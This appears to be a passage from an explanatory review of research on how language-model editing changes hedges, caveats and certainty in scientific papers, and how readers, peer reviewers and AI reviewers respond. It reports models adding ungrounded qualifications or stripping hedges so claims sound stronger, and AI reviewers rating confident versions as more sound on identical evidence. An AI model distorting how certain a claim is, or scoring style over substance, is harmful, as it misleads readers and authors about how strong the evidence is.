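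An instruction to avoid defensive writing cut the number of defensive statements to seven, but those reports also contained 51 unsupported facts, compared with two in the reports written without the instruction. Telling the model that it needn't consider doubts absent from the draft worked better, leaving only one defensive statement. Showing the model a list of objections and telling it to ignore the unlikely ones backfired. Chang suggests that putting an objection in the prompt makes the model more likely to write about it.

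A model did all the judging, and nobody has tested these instructions on research papers. In papers, the instructions could also suppress useful warnings, since 16 of the 60 qualifications that the PhD students checked were warranted. An author could instead ask the model to list its suggested qualifications separately, then check them against the full results and add only the warranted ones.

### AI reviewers like the additions

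Liao and colleagues compared paragraphs that a model had only polished with versions in which the same model had addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reviewed the rewrites and scored them from 1 to 10. When GPT-6-astra addressed the likely concerns, its versions scored 1.22 points higher overall and 1.84 points higher for soundness than its polished ones. Claude Opus 5.5's versions gained 0.69 points overall, although it added fewer qualifications.

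The versions differed in other ways too, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 defensive rewrites. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points and soundness by 1.12. The AI reviews now included complaints that claims were broad or that the paragraph didn't discuss its limitations.

This is good evidence that the qualifications raise scores, but the size of the effect is less certain. Deleting them also shortened the text, typically by about a fifth. Scores fell by 0.41 points when Grok removed less than 15% of the words and by 1.24 when it removed more than 23%, so the reviewers may partly have been responding to lost content. Deleting an equal number of other words would have been a useful comparison.

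The scoring instructions also contributed. Reviewers had to judge whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, which favours any text that claims less. The AI reviewers did notice excess caution, and criticised GPT-6-astra's defensive versions for it about five times as often as its polished ones. Yet even when they made this criticism of the GPT models' defensive versions, they gave them higher overall scores, on average, than the polished versions received. AI reviewers don't reward every kind of caution, though. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), all six AI reviewers scored low-confidence rewrites of papers below the originals.

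### Human readers find them harder to read

Four PhD students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's versions of 20 paragraphs. Each student saw ten polished and ten defensive versions, and never both versions of the same paragraph. These are the average ratings:

| Rating | Polished | Defensive |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of identifying the main claim (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
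| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers gave GPT-6-astra's defensive versions higher scores for clarity. Claude Sonnet 5's score, for example, rose from 5.35 to 6.96. The human readers found such versions harder to read. If journals relied on AI reviewers, authors would have a reason to add qualifications that make papers worse for people.

Four readers are too few to establish how researchers in general would react. The study's confidence intervals reflect differences between paragraphs, not between people, so another four readers might give quite different ratings. The students also answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the questions were too easy to show whether the extra qualifications impair understanding. The ratings don't show whether the added caution improved calibration, because the readers judged how certain the authors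 seemed, not whether the claims were likely to be true.

### Neutral essays and grammar edits

Caution can also mean not taking a side. In an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and those who relied heavily on a chatbot wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than those without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without a chatbot had been neutral, the share among heavy users would have been about 51%.

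Because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, it may have caused only part of the difference. People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. A neutral essay also may contain few hedges, since a writer can state confidently that money makes some people happy and others not.

The same researchers also measured how much models' edits changed an essay's meaning. These edits included the grammar edit that reversed a student's conclusion about self-driving cars. The researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings from before and after the edit.

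When Abdulhai and colleagues left the expert's comments out of the prompt, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini shifted the meaning only about a third as much. This smaller shift is a better guide to what happens when authors ask only for corrected grammar. It doesn't show whether their claims become more or less certain, because adding caution and removing it can move a text equally far from the original.

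### How this fits with certainty inflation

Most of the models tested by Belem and colleagues raised certainty more often than they lowered it. This is compatible with the finding that polishing adds no defensive caution, because the studies measure different things. If a model changes "statins may reduce cardiovascular events" to "statins reduce cardiovascular events", the certainty rises, but the number of ungrounded qualifications stays at zero. That number also had little room to fall, because the originals contained almost no such qualifications. The finding therefore doesn't show that polishing preserves the doubts already in a text.

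Liao and colleagues could have tested this, because they classified some claims as strengthened, but they don't report how many for polishing or any other request. In the experiment with repeated edits, GPT-6-astra's first round of polishing softened 6% of the claims and retracted or dropped almost none, so it must have kept or strengthened about 94%. If it strengthened even a tenth of the claims, it strengthened more than it softened.

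An experiment in *Paper Pilot* (2026) suggests that polishing can remove many hedges. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 revised three cautious paragraphs to make them "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions lost hedges or made stronger claims. GPT-4o-mini removed an average of 3.2 hedges per revision, and GPT-5.2 removed 3.7. Even with instructions to stay within the evidence, 28 of another 45 revisions had these problems, mostly lost hedges.

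This test was small and used invented paragraphs, and the word "compelling" encourages stronger claims. A revision also counted as drifting if it lost just one hedge. Still, GPT-5.2 removed hedges in this test and softened 24% of claims when asked to prepare a text for review, so the same model can change certainty in either direction.

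## Do readers use hedges to judge the strength of evidence?

Adding or removing hedges misleads readers only if they use hedges to decide how much to believe a claim. Many experiments have tested how people react to expressions of doubt, but most measured whether readers trusted the scientists or believed the claim. Few measured whether readers judged the evidence more accurately.

### An invented field with 100 claims

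Suppose researchers in a field publish 100 claims, 50 with strong evidence and 50 with weak evidence. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They hedge 10 of the strong claims and 40 of the weak ones. When other researchers test the claims, 90% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones hold up.

Of the 50 hedged claims, 25 (50%) hold up, 16 of them weak and 9 strong. Of the 50 unhedged claims, 40 (80%) hold up, 4 of them weak and 36 strong. Readers who have learned these rates from experience are perfectly calibrated, and they know which half of the literature is safer to rely on without reading the methods sections.

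Suppose authors polish their papers with a model that removes the hedges from a random 60% of the hedged claims. That moves 30 claims, 15 of which hold up, into the unhedged group. The group now has 80 claims, and 55 of them (69%) hold up. Readers who still expect 80% to hold up are overconfident about four-fifths of the claims they read.

The Brier score, a common measure of how accurate probability estimates are, puts a number on the damage. For each claim, take the probability the reader gave it, subtract 1 if the claim held up or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all claims, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

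Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

Here the reader sorts claims into two groups, hedged and unhedged. For each group *k*, *w*ₖ is its share of all claims, *p*ₖ is the probability the reader gives that a claim in the group holds up, and *o*ₖ is the share of the group's claims that do hold up. The share of all claims in the field that hold up is *ō*.

- Calibration error is the sum of *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² over the groups. It is zero if the reader's expectations are right for each group.
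- Resolution is the sum of *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)². It is larger when the groups differ more in how often their claims hold up.
- Base uncertainty is *ō*(1 − *ō*), which no change of wording can affect.

In this field, *ō* is 0.65. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.0225 with the original wording. After the model's edits, it is 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.0375² = 0.0056, a quarter as much.

A model that adds hedges at random does the same damage. The table compares these edits with a case in which both happen at once:

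| Wording | Hedged claims that hold up | Unhedged claims that hold up | Resolution | Brier score if readers relearn the rates | Brier score if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' own | 50% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Hedge removed from 60% of hedged claims | 50% | 69% | 0.0056 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
| Hedge added to 60% of unhedged claims | 61% | 80% | 0.0056 | 0.222 | 0.232 |
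| Both | 68% | 62% | 0.0009 | 0.227 | 0.259 |

Readers who ignore hedges and give every claim a 65% chance of being true score 0.228. After the model removes hedges, readers who keep their old expectations score worse than this, so paying attention to the wording now makes their judgments less accurate. Readers who relearn how often claims with each wording are true become calibrated again, but lose three-quarters of the benefit they used to get from hedges.

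When both edits happen, the field still has 50 hedged claims, so a researcher counting hedges would find no change. But a hedged claim is now slightly more likely to hold up than an unhedged one. Readers who keep their old expectations score 0.259, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time.

Editing at random causes the damage. If the model removed hedges only from the ten strong claims that had them, resolution would nearly double, to 0.042. But to do that, the model would need the evidence behind each claim, which it often lacks.

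Relearning is also harder than the table makes it look. Readers would have to find out which claims failed. That can take years, and by then authors may be using a different model that hedges differently. The example also assumes that readers lower their expectations when they see a hedge. If they don't, the authors' hedges weren't helping readers to begin with.

### Trust in the scientists

A hedge can change readers' opinion of the author without changing their view of the evidence. A reader who admires a scientist for admitting a study's limits might even believe a weak finding more because of the caveat.

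Jensen (2008) had 601 students read news about cancer research. According to Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, the students trusted the scientists more when the article mentioned the study's limitations, but did not see them as more expert. The review covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants.

Who expresses the doubt also matters. In Jensen's *Simplifying Science* (2007), 910 students read cancer stories with no, low or high uncertainty, attributed either to the scientists who had done the research or to outsiders. The students found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy when there was more uncertainty and it came from the scientists who had done the research. A caveat that a language model adds to a paper also appears in the author's voice, so it could earn the author some trust even if nothing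 in the study supports it.

Other experiments give less consistent results. Gustafson and Rice list six articles in which pointing out gaps or limitations had a positive effect on outcomes such as trust, belief or willingness to act, and seven in which it had a negative effect. One article is on both lists. Most of the negative effects in the review come instead from reports that scientists disagree with each other. Numerical ranges seem safer. Gustafson and Rice write that ranges had only positive or neutral effects, but they also list a 1995 article in which ranges raised trust and lowered perceived expertise.

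More recent experiments suggest that hedging reduces trust in scientists only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) combined four online experiments with 4,249 participants. An explicit statement that a figure was uncertain lowered trust in its source by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while a numerical range made almost no difference.

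Authors who worry that caveats will reduce public trust therefore have little reason to let a model delete them. But readers could trust a cautious author and a confident one almost equally whether or not they can tell which finding is weaker.

### Believing the claim

In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the statement. An explicit statement of doubt therefore makes people believe a figure less, and it affects trust in the figure much more than trust in its source.

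The second experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on hedges to show how strong the evidence is. Van der Bles and colleagues varied the amount of uncertainty by halving or doubling the range and changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes didn't significantly affect how uncertain the number seemed. Readers trusted the number slightly more when the uncertainty was small than when it was moderate, but neither group's trust differed significantly from that of readers who read that it was large.

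Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people may have been unable to tell whether a range was wide for an unemployment figure, but that doesn't explain why "slightly" and "a lot" had such similar effects. However, each participant saw only one version and might have noticed the difference if shown both. If readers of research papers react the same way, they can use hedges to tell which claims are doubtful, but not which of two doubtful claims is weaker. A model that weakens "a lot" to "somewhat" would then do little harm, because readers were not using the distinction.

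Some hedges have no visible effect on how uncertain a figure seems. In van der Bles and colleagues' third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than those who read only the number. In the fourth, on migration, "around" made no difference either. The researchers then tested 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Adding "estimated" to the unemployment rate didn't significantly change how uncertain it seemed. Adding a range as well raised perceived uncertainty slightly, from 3.31 to 3.56, without significantly affecting trust in the number or in the statisticians.

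These texts reported official statistics, and uncertainty about a count differs from doubt about whether a drug works. In *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025) tested hedges in a report of a research finding. They edited a *Washington Post* article about combining different brands of Covid-19 vaccine so that its claims either included or omitted words such as "may" and "could".

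Among 431 US adults, the hedges raised perceived uncertainty from 3.39 to 3.70 on a seven-point scale, a small and barely statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.04). Among 837 students, they had no significant effect on perceived uncertainty. The hedges did not significantly change either group's trust in the scientists or the article, attitudes to the booster, or plans to get one.

Wicke and colleagues also tested a caveat by adding to some versions of the article that the study was a preprint and that outside experts had not yet evaluated it. Students who read this caveat saw the science as less certain. The general public noticed the caveat but did not see the science as less certain. Those who noticed it most thought the science was slightly *more* certain (a correlation of 0.20), possibly because they took the disclosure as a sign of honesty. Keeping a caveat in a text therefore doesn't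 guarantee that readers will interpret it as a warning.

Caveats affect how confident readers think the researchers are. In the first of four experiments in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019), 164 people each read nine short news stories. A third of the stories had no caveat, a third ended with a call for more research, and a third ended with both the call and an explanation of why more research was needed. In this experiment and two similar ones, readers thought the researchers were more cautious when there was a caveat, and found the stories just as interesting. But readers can recognise that a scientist is being cautious and still believe the claim.

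### What "may" means to different readers

Even readers who pay attention to hedges may disagree about how much doubt those hedges express. Van der Bles and colleagues note that many studies have found considerable variation in how people interpret words such as "likely" and "unlikely". People surveyed about GRADE's wording had a similar problem with "may".

In the invented field, 50% of hedged claims hold up. Suppose one reader takes "may" to mean a 30% chance and another takes it to mean 70%, while both correctly expect 80% of unhedged claims to hold up. Each has a calibration error of 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, which cancels almost all of the 0.0225 they gain from resolution. Their Brier scores are 0.225, barely better than the 0.228 they would get by ignoring hedges. Rewording the claims more cautiously would help the reader who assumes 70% but further mislead the one who assumes 30%.

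Such readers could look well calibrated as a group, since 30% and 70% average to the correct 50%. Researchers testing calibration therefore need to examine individual readers as well as the average.

### Causal wording in headlines

Changing a verb can have a clearer effect than adding a word such as "estimated". In four experiments, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused another. Participants distinguished three levels:

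- Direct statements such as "makes" and "increases" sounded the most causal.
- "Can make" and "can increase" came next.
- "Might cause", "linked" and "associated with" came last, and readers did not consistently separate them from one another.

The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that participants saw "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable, although style guides treat "may" as a stronger claim than the other two. Participants rated headlines with these words as no more causal than purely correlational ones, and sometimes as less causal.

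A model that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" therefore moves a claim from the bottom level to the top, and readers who can compare the two versions are likely to notice the difference in meaning. Changing "is associated with" to "may cause" turns a correlation into a possible cause, but few readers would interpret the sentence differently. A word-by-word comparison of a draft and its edited version could treat these changes as equally serious, although the first probably affects readers much more.

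Adams and colleagues seem to have found a stronger effect of "may" than Wicke and colleagues did, perhaps because the tasks differed. People who rate a series of headlines for causality will almost certainly notice the verb, while someone reading a whole article about vaccines has many other things to react to. Ordinary reading is closer to the second task, so a missing "may" probably affects readers less than the headline experiments suggest.

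A study's topic can also affect readers' judgments more than its wording does. Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024), in *Causal language and statistics instruction*, gave readers descriptions of studies with differently worded findings. The wording affected how causal readers thought the relationship was, but their answers varied far more between studies than between wordings. Readers may already have opinions about whether, say, a habit causes a disease that the choice of verb does little to change.

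### How the public, scientists and models read generics

Many of the overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found had only changed the past tense to the present. Whether this misleads readers depends on how they interpret generic claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Peters and colleagues tested how people and chatbots interpret such claims, using 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and 100 sets of responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

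Each participant read 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Six were generics, six were in the past tense, and six were hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Participants rated each on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to engage with it further. Different participants saw the same conclusion in different forms, so differences in content can't explain the effect of wording.

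Averaged over all the groups, including the models, past-tense conclusions seemed 0.36 points less widely applicable than generic ones, and hedged conclusions 0.30 points less. Credibility changed much less, with past-tense conclusions 0.05 points more credible than generic ones and hedged conclusions 0.14 points less credible.

Differences between groups were often larger. This table shows how ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople:

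| Group | How widely the finding applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A biomedical researcher who writes a generic is likely to have a narrower claim in mind than a member of the public who reads it. On average, that gap is larger than the effect of changing a generic into a hedged statement, so hedging would probably close only part of it.

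Changing tense also affected groups differently. Turning a generic into a past-tense statement lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applied by 0.49 points more than laypeople's. The two models' ratings moved in the opposite direction relative to laypeople's, by 0.20 and 0.28 points. Ratings don't show how a model works internally, but models that don't associate the past tense with a narrower claim might also change the tense freely when they summarise.

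Laypeople may not notice the tense. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) reports that readers found generic headlines slightly broader and more important than headlines with "some", but no different in either respect from past-tense headlines. Peters and colleagues suggest that their result differed because their sample included experts. If so, changing only the tense in a summary would mislead psychologists more than patients, but dropping "some" would affect patients too.

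Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, while DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time. Few people liked "might", and one participant objected that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". So readers may see "suggests" as a sign of appropriate caution and "might" as a sign that the author has nothing to report, but a count of hedges treats the two words as equivalent.

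The scientists gave lower ratings than the public, but their ratings were not necessarily more accurate. Peters and colleagues did not compare any rating with the evidence behind the claim, and a low rating can also be wrong. For example, large trials strongly support the conclusion that statins reduce cardiovascular events, so a sceptical expert could underrate it. Another of the 18 conclusions, that parental phubbing happens when parents ignore their children because of excessive smartphone use, is more a definition than a finding, so it isn't clear what an accurate rating would be.

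### Experts reading AI-edited papers

None of the experiments so far used texts that a language model had edited. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) ran a pilot study with 20 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve paragraphs from papers published in 2022, mostly from the introductions. The prompts were ones that colleagues and students actually used, such as "Please polish the following text".

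Each researcher compared 20 pairs of paragraphs without being told which was the original, and two researchers judged each pair. On a scale where 2 is a strong preference for the AI-edited version and −2 a strong preference for the original, these were the average scores:

| Quality | Average preference | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 | 0.12 |
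| Trustworthiness | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The experts found the edited paragraphs clearer and more exciting but only slightly more trustworthy, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.054). Individual experts disagreed, with some clearly trusting the human versions more and others strongly preferring the AI versions. In interviews afterwards, five participants were generally negative about AI writing, although the group had rated it favourably.

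Polishing made the text more appealing without making experts trust it much more, which is mildly reassuring. But Miletić and Falk defined trustworthiness partly as presenting arguments clearly, so even the small preference in trust may reflect clarity. They did not report whether the edits removed any hedges. The paragraphs also came from introductions, which tend to describe a problem and earlier work and have few new results to overstate. Most readers see only one version of a paper, and an expert who prefers neither version in a comparison might still be too confident after reading one alone.

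GPT-3.5 is old, and newer models edit differently. The four students who read GPT-6-astra's rewrites, for example, thought the defensive ones sounded less certain.

For the general public, simpler wording can improve understanding and trust. In *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, a researcher describes experiments with short summaries of scientific papers. GPT-4's summaries used more common words than the scientists' own, such as "job" instead of "occupation". People who read them understood the science better and thought better of the scientists. The research was the same, so the improved opinion came from the writing. If a simpler summary of a weak study leaves out its main caveat, readers could understand what the researchers did, think better of them and still overestimate the finding.

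### Do readers judge the evidence accurately?

None of the studies described here tests whether readers of AI-edited papers are well calibrated. A few experiments measured whether readers remembered or understood findings, which is different from knowing how far to trust those findings. Jensen's 910 students answered questions about the articles they had read, and adding uncertainty generally made no difference to how much they learned. It may have helped students who were not anxious about cancer and hindered those who were, but this result was only marginally significant. The people who read GPT-4's summaries showed better comprehension. Gustafson and Rice excluded experiments that measured whether people had understood a message correctly, so their review doesn't help here, despite the large number of studies it covers.

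A direct test would need findings that other teams have already tried to replicate, and readers who don't know whether those attempts succeeded. Each reader would see either the authors' wording or a version that a model had polished, and estimate the chance that each finding replicated. Researchers could then calculate calibration error and resolution for both groups. They should also include readers who see the methods and data, as journal reviewers do, because these readers may rely less on the wording.

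Such a study would need many findings. In the invented field, removing hedges lowered the share of unhedged claims that hold up from 80% to 69%. With 80 unhedged claims, that share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so even an 11-point drop would be only about twice what chance typically produces. Recruiting thousands of readers wouldn't solve this problem if they all judged the same ten papers.

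## Does peer review correct overconfident wording or reward it?

Reviewers see a paper's methods and results, and they can ask the authors to tone down a claim before publication. If they did this reliably, a language model's deletion of a "may" from the draft would matter much less. Human reviewers get authors to admit more limitations, but the wording of the claims changes little. AI reviewers tend to score a heavily hedged paper below a confident version with the same results.

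### Submitted and published versions of the same trial

*Impact of peer review on discussion of study limitations* (Keserlioglu, Kilicoglu and ter Riet, 2019) compared the submitted and published versions of 446 reports of randomised trials from 27 BioMed Central journals and *BMJ Open*. It used software to search each discussion section for sentences that acknowledge a limitation and for 190 hedging terms.

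The manuscripts had 2.48 limitation sentences on average, and the published versions had 3.87. Of the 202 manuscripts that mentioned no limitations, 63 mentioned at least one by publication, but eight other papers lost all of theirs. That left 147 published papers, a third of the total, that mentioned none. After adjustment for the journal's impact factor, the size of its editorial team and the authors' English, the estimated average gain was only 0.62 sentences, which could be due to chance. But these factors are the same before and after review, so they can't explain why papers gained limitation sentences.

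Hedging barely changed, rising from 20.6 to 21.3 hedges per thousand words, or about one more in a 1,500-word discussion. Keserlioglu and colleagues looked closely at the papers with the largest rise and the largest fall in hedging, and found that reviewers had asked for softer statements in some places and less speculation in others. If both kinds of request are common, their effects would cancel out in the average. The software also counted hedges in every sentence of the discussion, including those that make no claim, so its count could easily miss a few important corrections.

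Even a well-chosen limitation may not help if it appears only in the body of the paper. If the statin researchers add a paragraph about their patients' ages but leave "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in the abstract, people who read only the abstract will still think the finding applies to everyone.

### A funder that checks for spin

Reviewers seem to correct more overconfident wording when they are instructed to compare conclusions with results. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, has to publish a report on every project it funds, so its editors can't reject a report. They return it for revision until it meets PCORI's standards. Among other problems, they look for spin, which is reporting that makes results seem more favourable than they are, such as claiming a benefit when the result isn't statistically significant or claiming causation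 without a suitable study design.

*Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examined the feedback on 64 of these reports. Reviewers or editors identified spin in 55 of them. The report writers revised 38 of the 55 in response and gave a satisfactory reason for not changing another nine.

The comments about spin were potentially relevant to 44 journal articles from the same projects. The same spin appeared in 27 of them, even though journals normally send articles to their own reviewers. It was about as common in articles accepted after the funder's feedback (58%) as in those accepted before it (63%). Authors who had corrected the report apparently didn't always make the same correction in the article.

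This is not a controlled comparison of two kinds of review. PCORI reports can be 15,000 words long, which leaves more room for qualifications than a 3,000-word article. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also recorded only the spin that reviewers noticed, and they gave authors credit for partial corrections. In one case, a reviewer wanted a warning about confounding (another factor that could explain the result) in the abstract, but the authors put it only in the discussion.

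Ordinary reviewers may miss a lot of spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* describes a study in which reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers they reviewed, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin to the abstract's conclusion.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to analyse the correspondence between reviewers and authors at *Nature Communications* from 2017 to 2024. They found that reviewers directed their criticism disproportionately at a paper's core claims, mostly in the first round. But this criticism may not soften the wording, because a reviewer who doubts a claim can ask for another experiment instead. If the experiment succeeds, the claim can stay as strong as before.

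### Preprints and journal articles

Most journals don't publish the manuscripts that authors submit, so researchers often study preprints instead. Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, found 66 studies with both a preprint and a journal article. In 19 of them (29%), the abstract's conclusion had changed. Including changes between the first and latest versions of the same preprint, they counted 40 changes. The most common, in 12 cases, was adding uncertainty to a positive conclusion, such as "might be effective" or a call for more studies.

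This is the clearest sign in these comparisons that papers become more cautious, but journal reviewers may not be the only cause. Conclusions also changed in 18 of the 91 preprints (20%) that authors had updated on the preprint server. Some authors had new data, and others may have responded to comments from colleagues.

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and published abstracts of 184 papers from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The main conclusion changed substantially in 17.2% of the abstracts about Covid-19 and 7.2% of the others. Over half of the abstracts had smaller changes, and many became stronger in one place and weaker in another. Brierley and colleagues warn that they did not measure the effect of peer review, because some authors post a preprint only after a journal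 has reviewed or rejected it.

The main conclusion of a trial rarely changes between preprint and journal article. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* covers 119 trials with both versions. In 65 of them, the two versions differed in outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions, but the main conclusion changed in only two. The evidence on spin is mixed. According to *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, Bero and colleagues found only marginal changes in spin across 67 preprint-article pairs, whereas Brierley and colleagues cite a comparison by Kataoka that found more spin in preprints of trials.

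A paper that sounds overconfident when submitted will therefore usually sound much the same when published. Nearly all of these papers predate ChatGPT, so they can't show whether reviewers would notice a model's edits. Reviewers are at a disadvantage because they don't normally see the draft from before the edit.

### Polished writing has stopped signalling quality

Reviewers have also lost the clue De Vaan described, because polished prose is no longer a sign of good research. De Vaan's evidence comes from work with Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who analysed about 2.1 million preprints in the natural and social sciences, posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified probable AI assistance from the words in the abstracts and scored writing complexity from sentence and word length. They then checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal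 or conference by June 2024.

Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. Promotional language followed the same pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues also found this pattern in reviewers' scores, using 28,000 reviews of the 7,243 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024.

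The study takes the worse peer review results of papers with more elaborate AI prose as a sign of weaker research, but reviewers may instead have recognised the style and marked it down. The study can't rule this out because it measures quality by peer review outcomes. Authors who left a model's elaborate prose unedited may also have been less careful with the research. In any case, the elaborate prose evidently didn't win reviewers over.

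These results concern complex or promotional writing rather than hedging, so they don't show how reviewers respond to a missing "may". Reviewers may also have less time to notice missing hedges, because authors who adopted AI went on to post 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the preprint server. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which are no better as a guide to whether a particular claim is too strong.

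### AI reviewers prefer confident papers

Models could do some of this work. *RIGOURATE* reports that three large AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI, used them in 2025 to help with tasks such as checking reproducibility or the quality of reviews, but kept them out of editorial decisions. Individual reviewers also use them.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues tested whether a paper's tone affects the score an AI reviewer gives it. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each twice, once in a more confident style and once in a more cautious one. They told it to leave every claim, number and citation unchanged. Six models then separately reviewed each version and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a score above 4.5 as an acceptance.

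| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Ratio | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
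| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six models scored the confident version higher more often than lower, by ratios of 1.3 to 7 excluding ties. Ties were common. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gave both versions the same score in 54% of cases.

Some of the changed decisions are due to chance, because a model can score the same text differently each time. The experiment also included versions in the style of native and non-native English speakers. The AI reviewers had no consistent preference between those, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still accepted only one of the two for 22% of papers, close to the 25% for the confident and cautious versions. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of the effect of tone. By that measure, a confident style raised the acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points with Claude, 12 with GLM, and 5 with both GPT-5.5 and Gemini.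 Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so tone made almost no difference to their decisions.

All six models scored the confident versions significantly higher for soundness, significance and evidence. The evidence was the same in both versions, so the confident tone raised the models' ratings of the science itself. Only three models scored the confident versions significantly higher for clarity, although a reviewer could reasonably give a paper full of hedges a lower clarity score because it is harder to read.

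### A penalty for heavy hedging

The cautious versions hedged far more than an ordinary machine-learning paper, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. The confident versions had 0.8, so the comparison is mostly between heavy hedging and very little.

The researchers also had the AI reviewers score the original papers to see how each style, cautious or confident, affected the scores. All six scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher, while Claude and Gemini scored them significantly lower.

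Rewriting seems to lower some scores whatever the tone. The instructions told the model to remove references to appendices, for instance, which could make a paper look less thorough. The versions in non-native style help to separate this from the effect of confidence, because a model rewrote them too but kept hedges and boosters at about their original rates:

| | Original | Non-native style | Confident | Cautious |
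|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges per 1,000 words | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Boosters per 1,000 words | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Score from GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Score from Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Score from Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Score from Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| Score from GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

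Every AI reviewer gave the confident and non-native versions almost identical scores, and the cautious versions scored lower. So they penalised heavy hedging but gave little or no reward for extra confidence.

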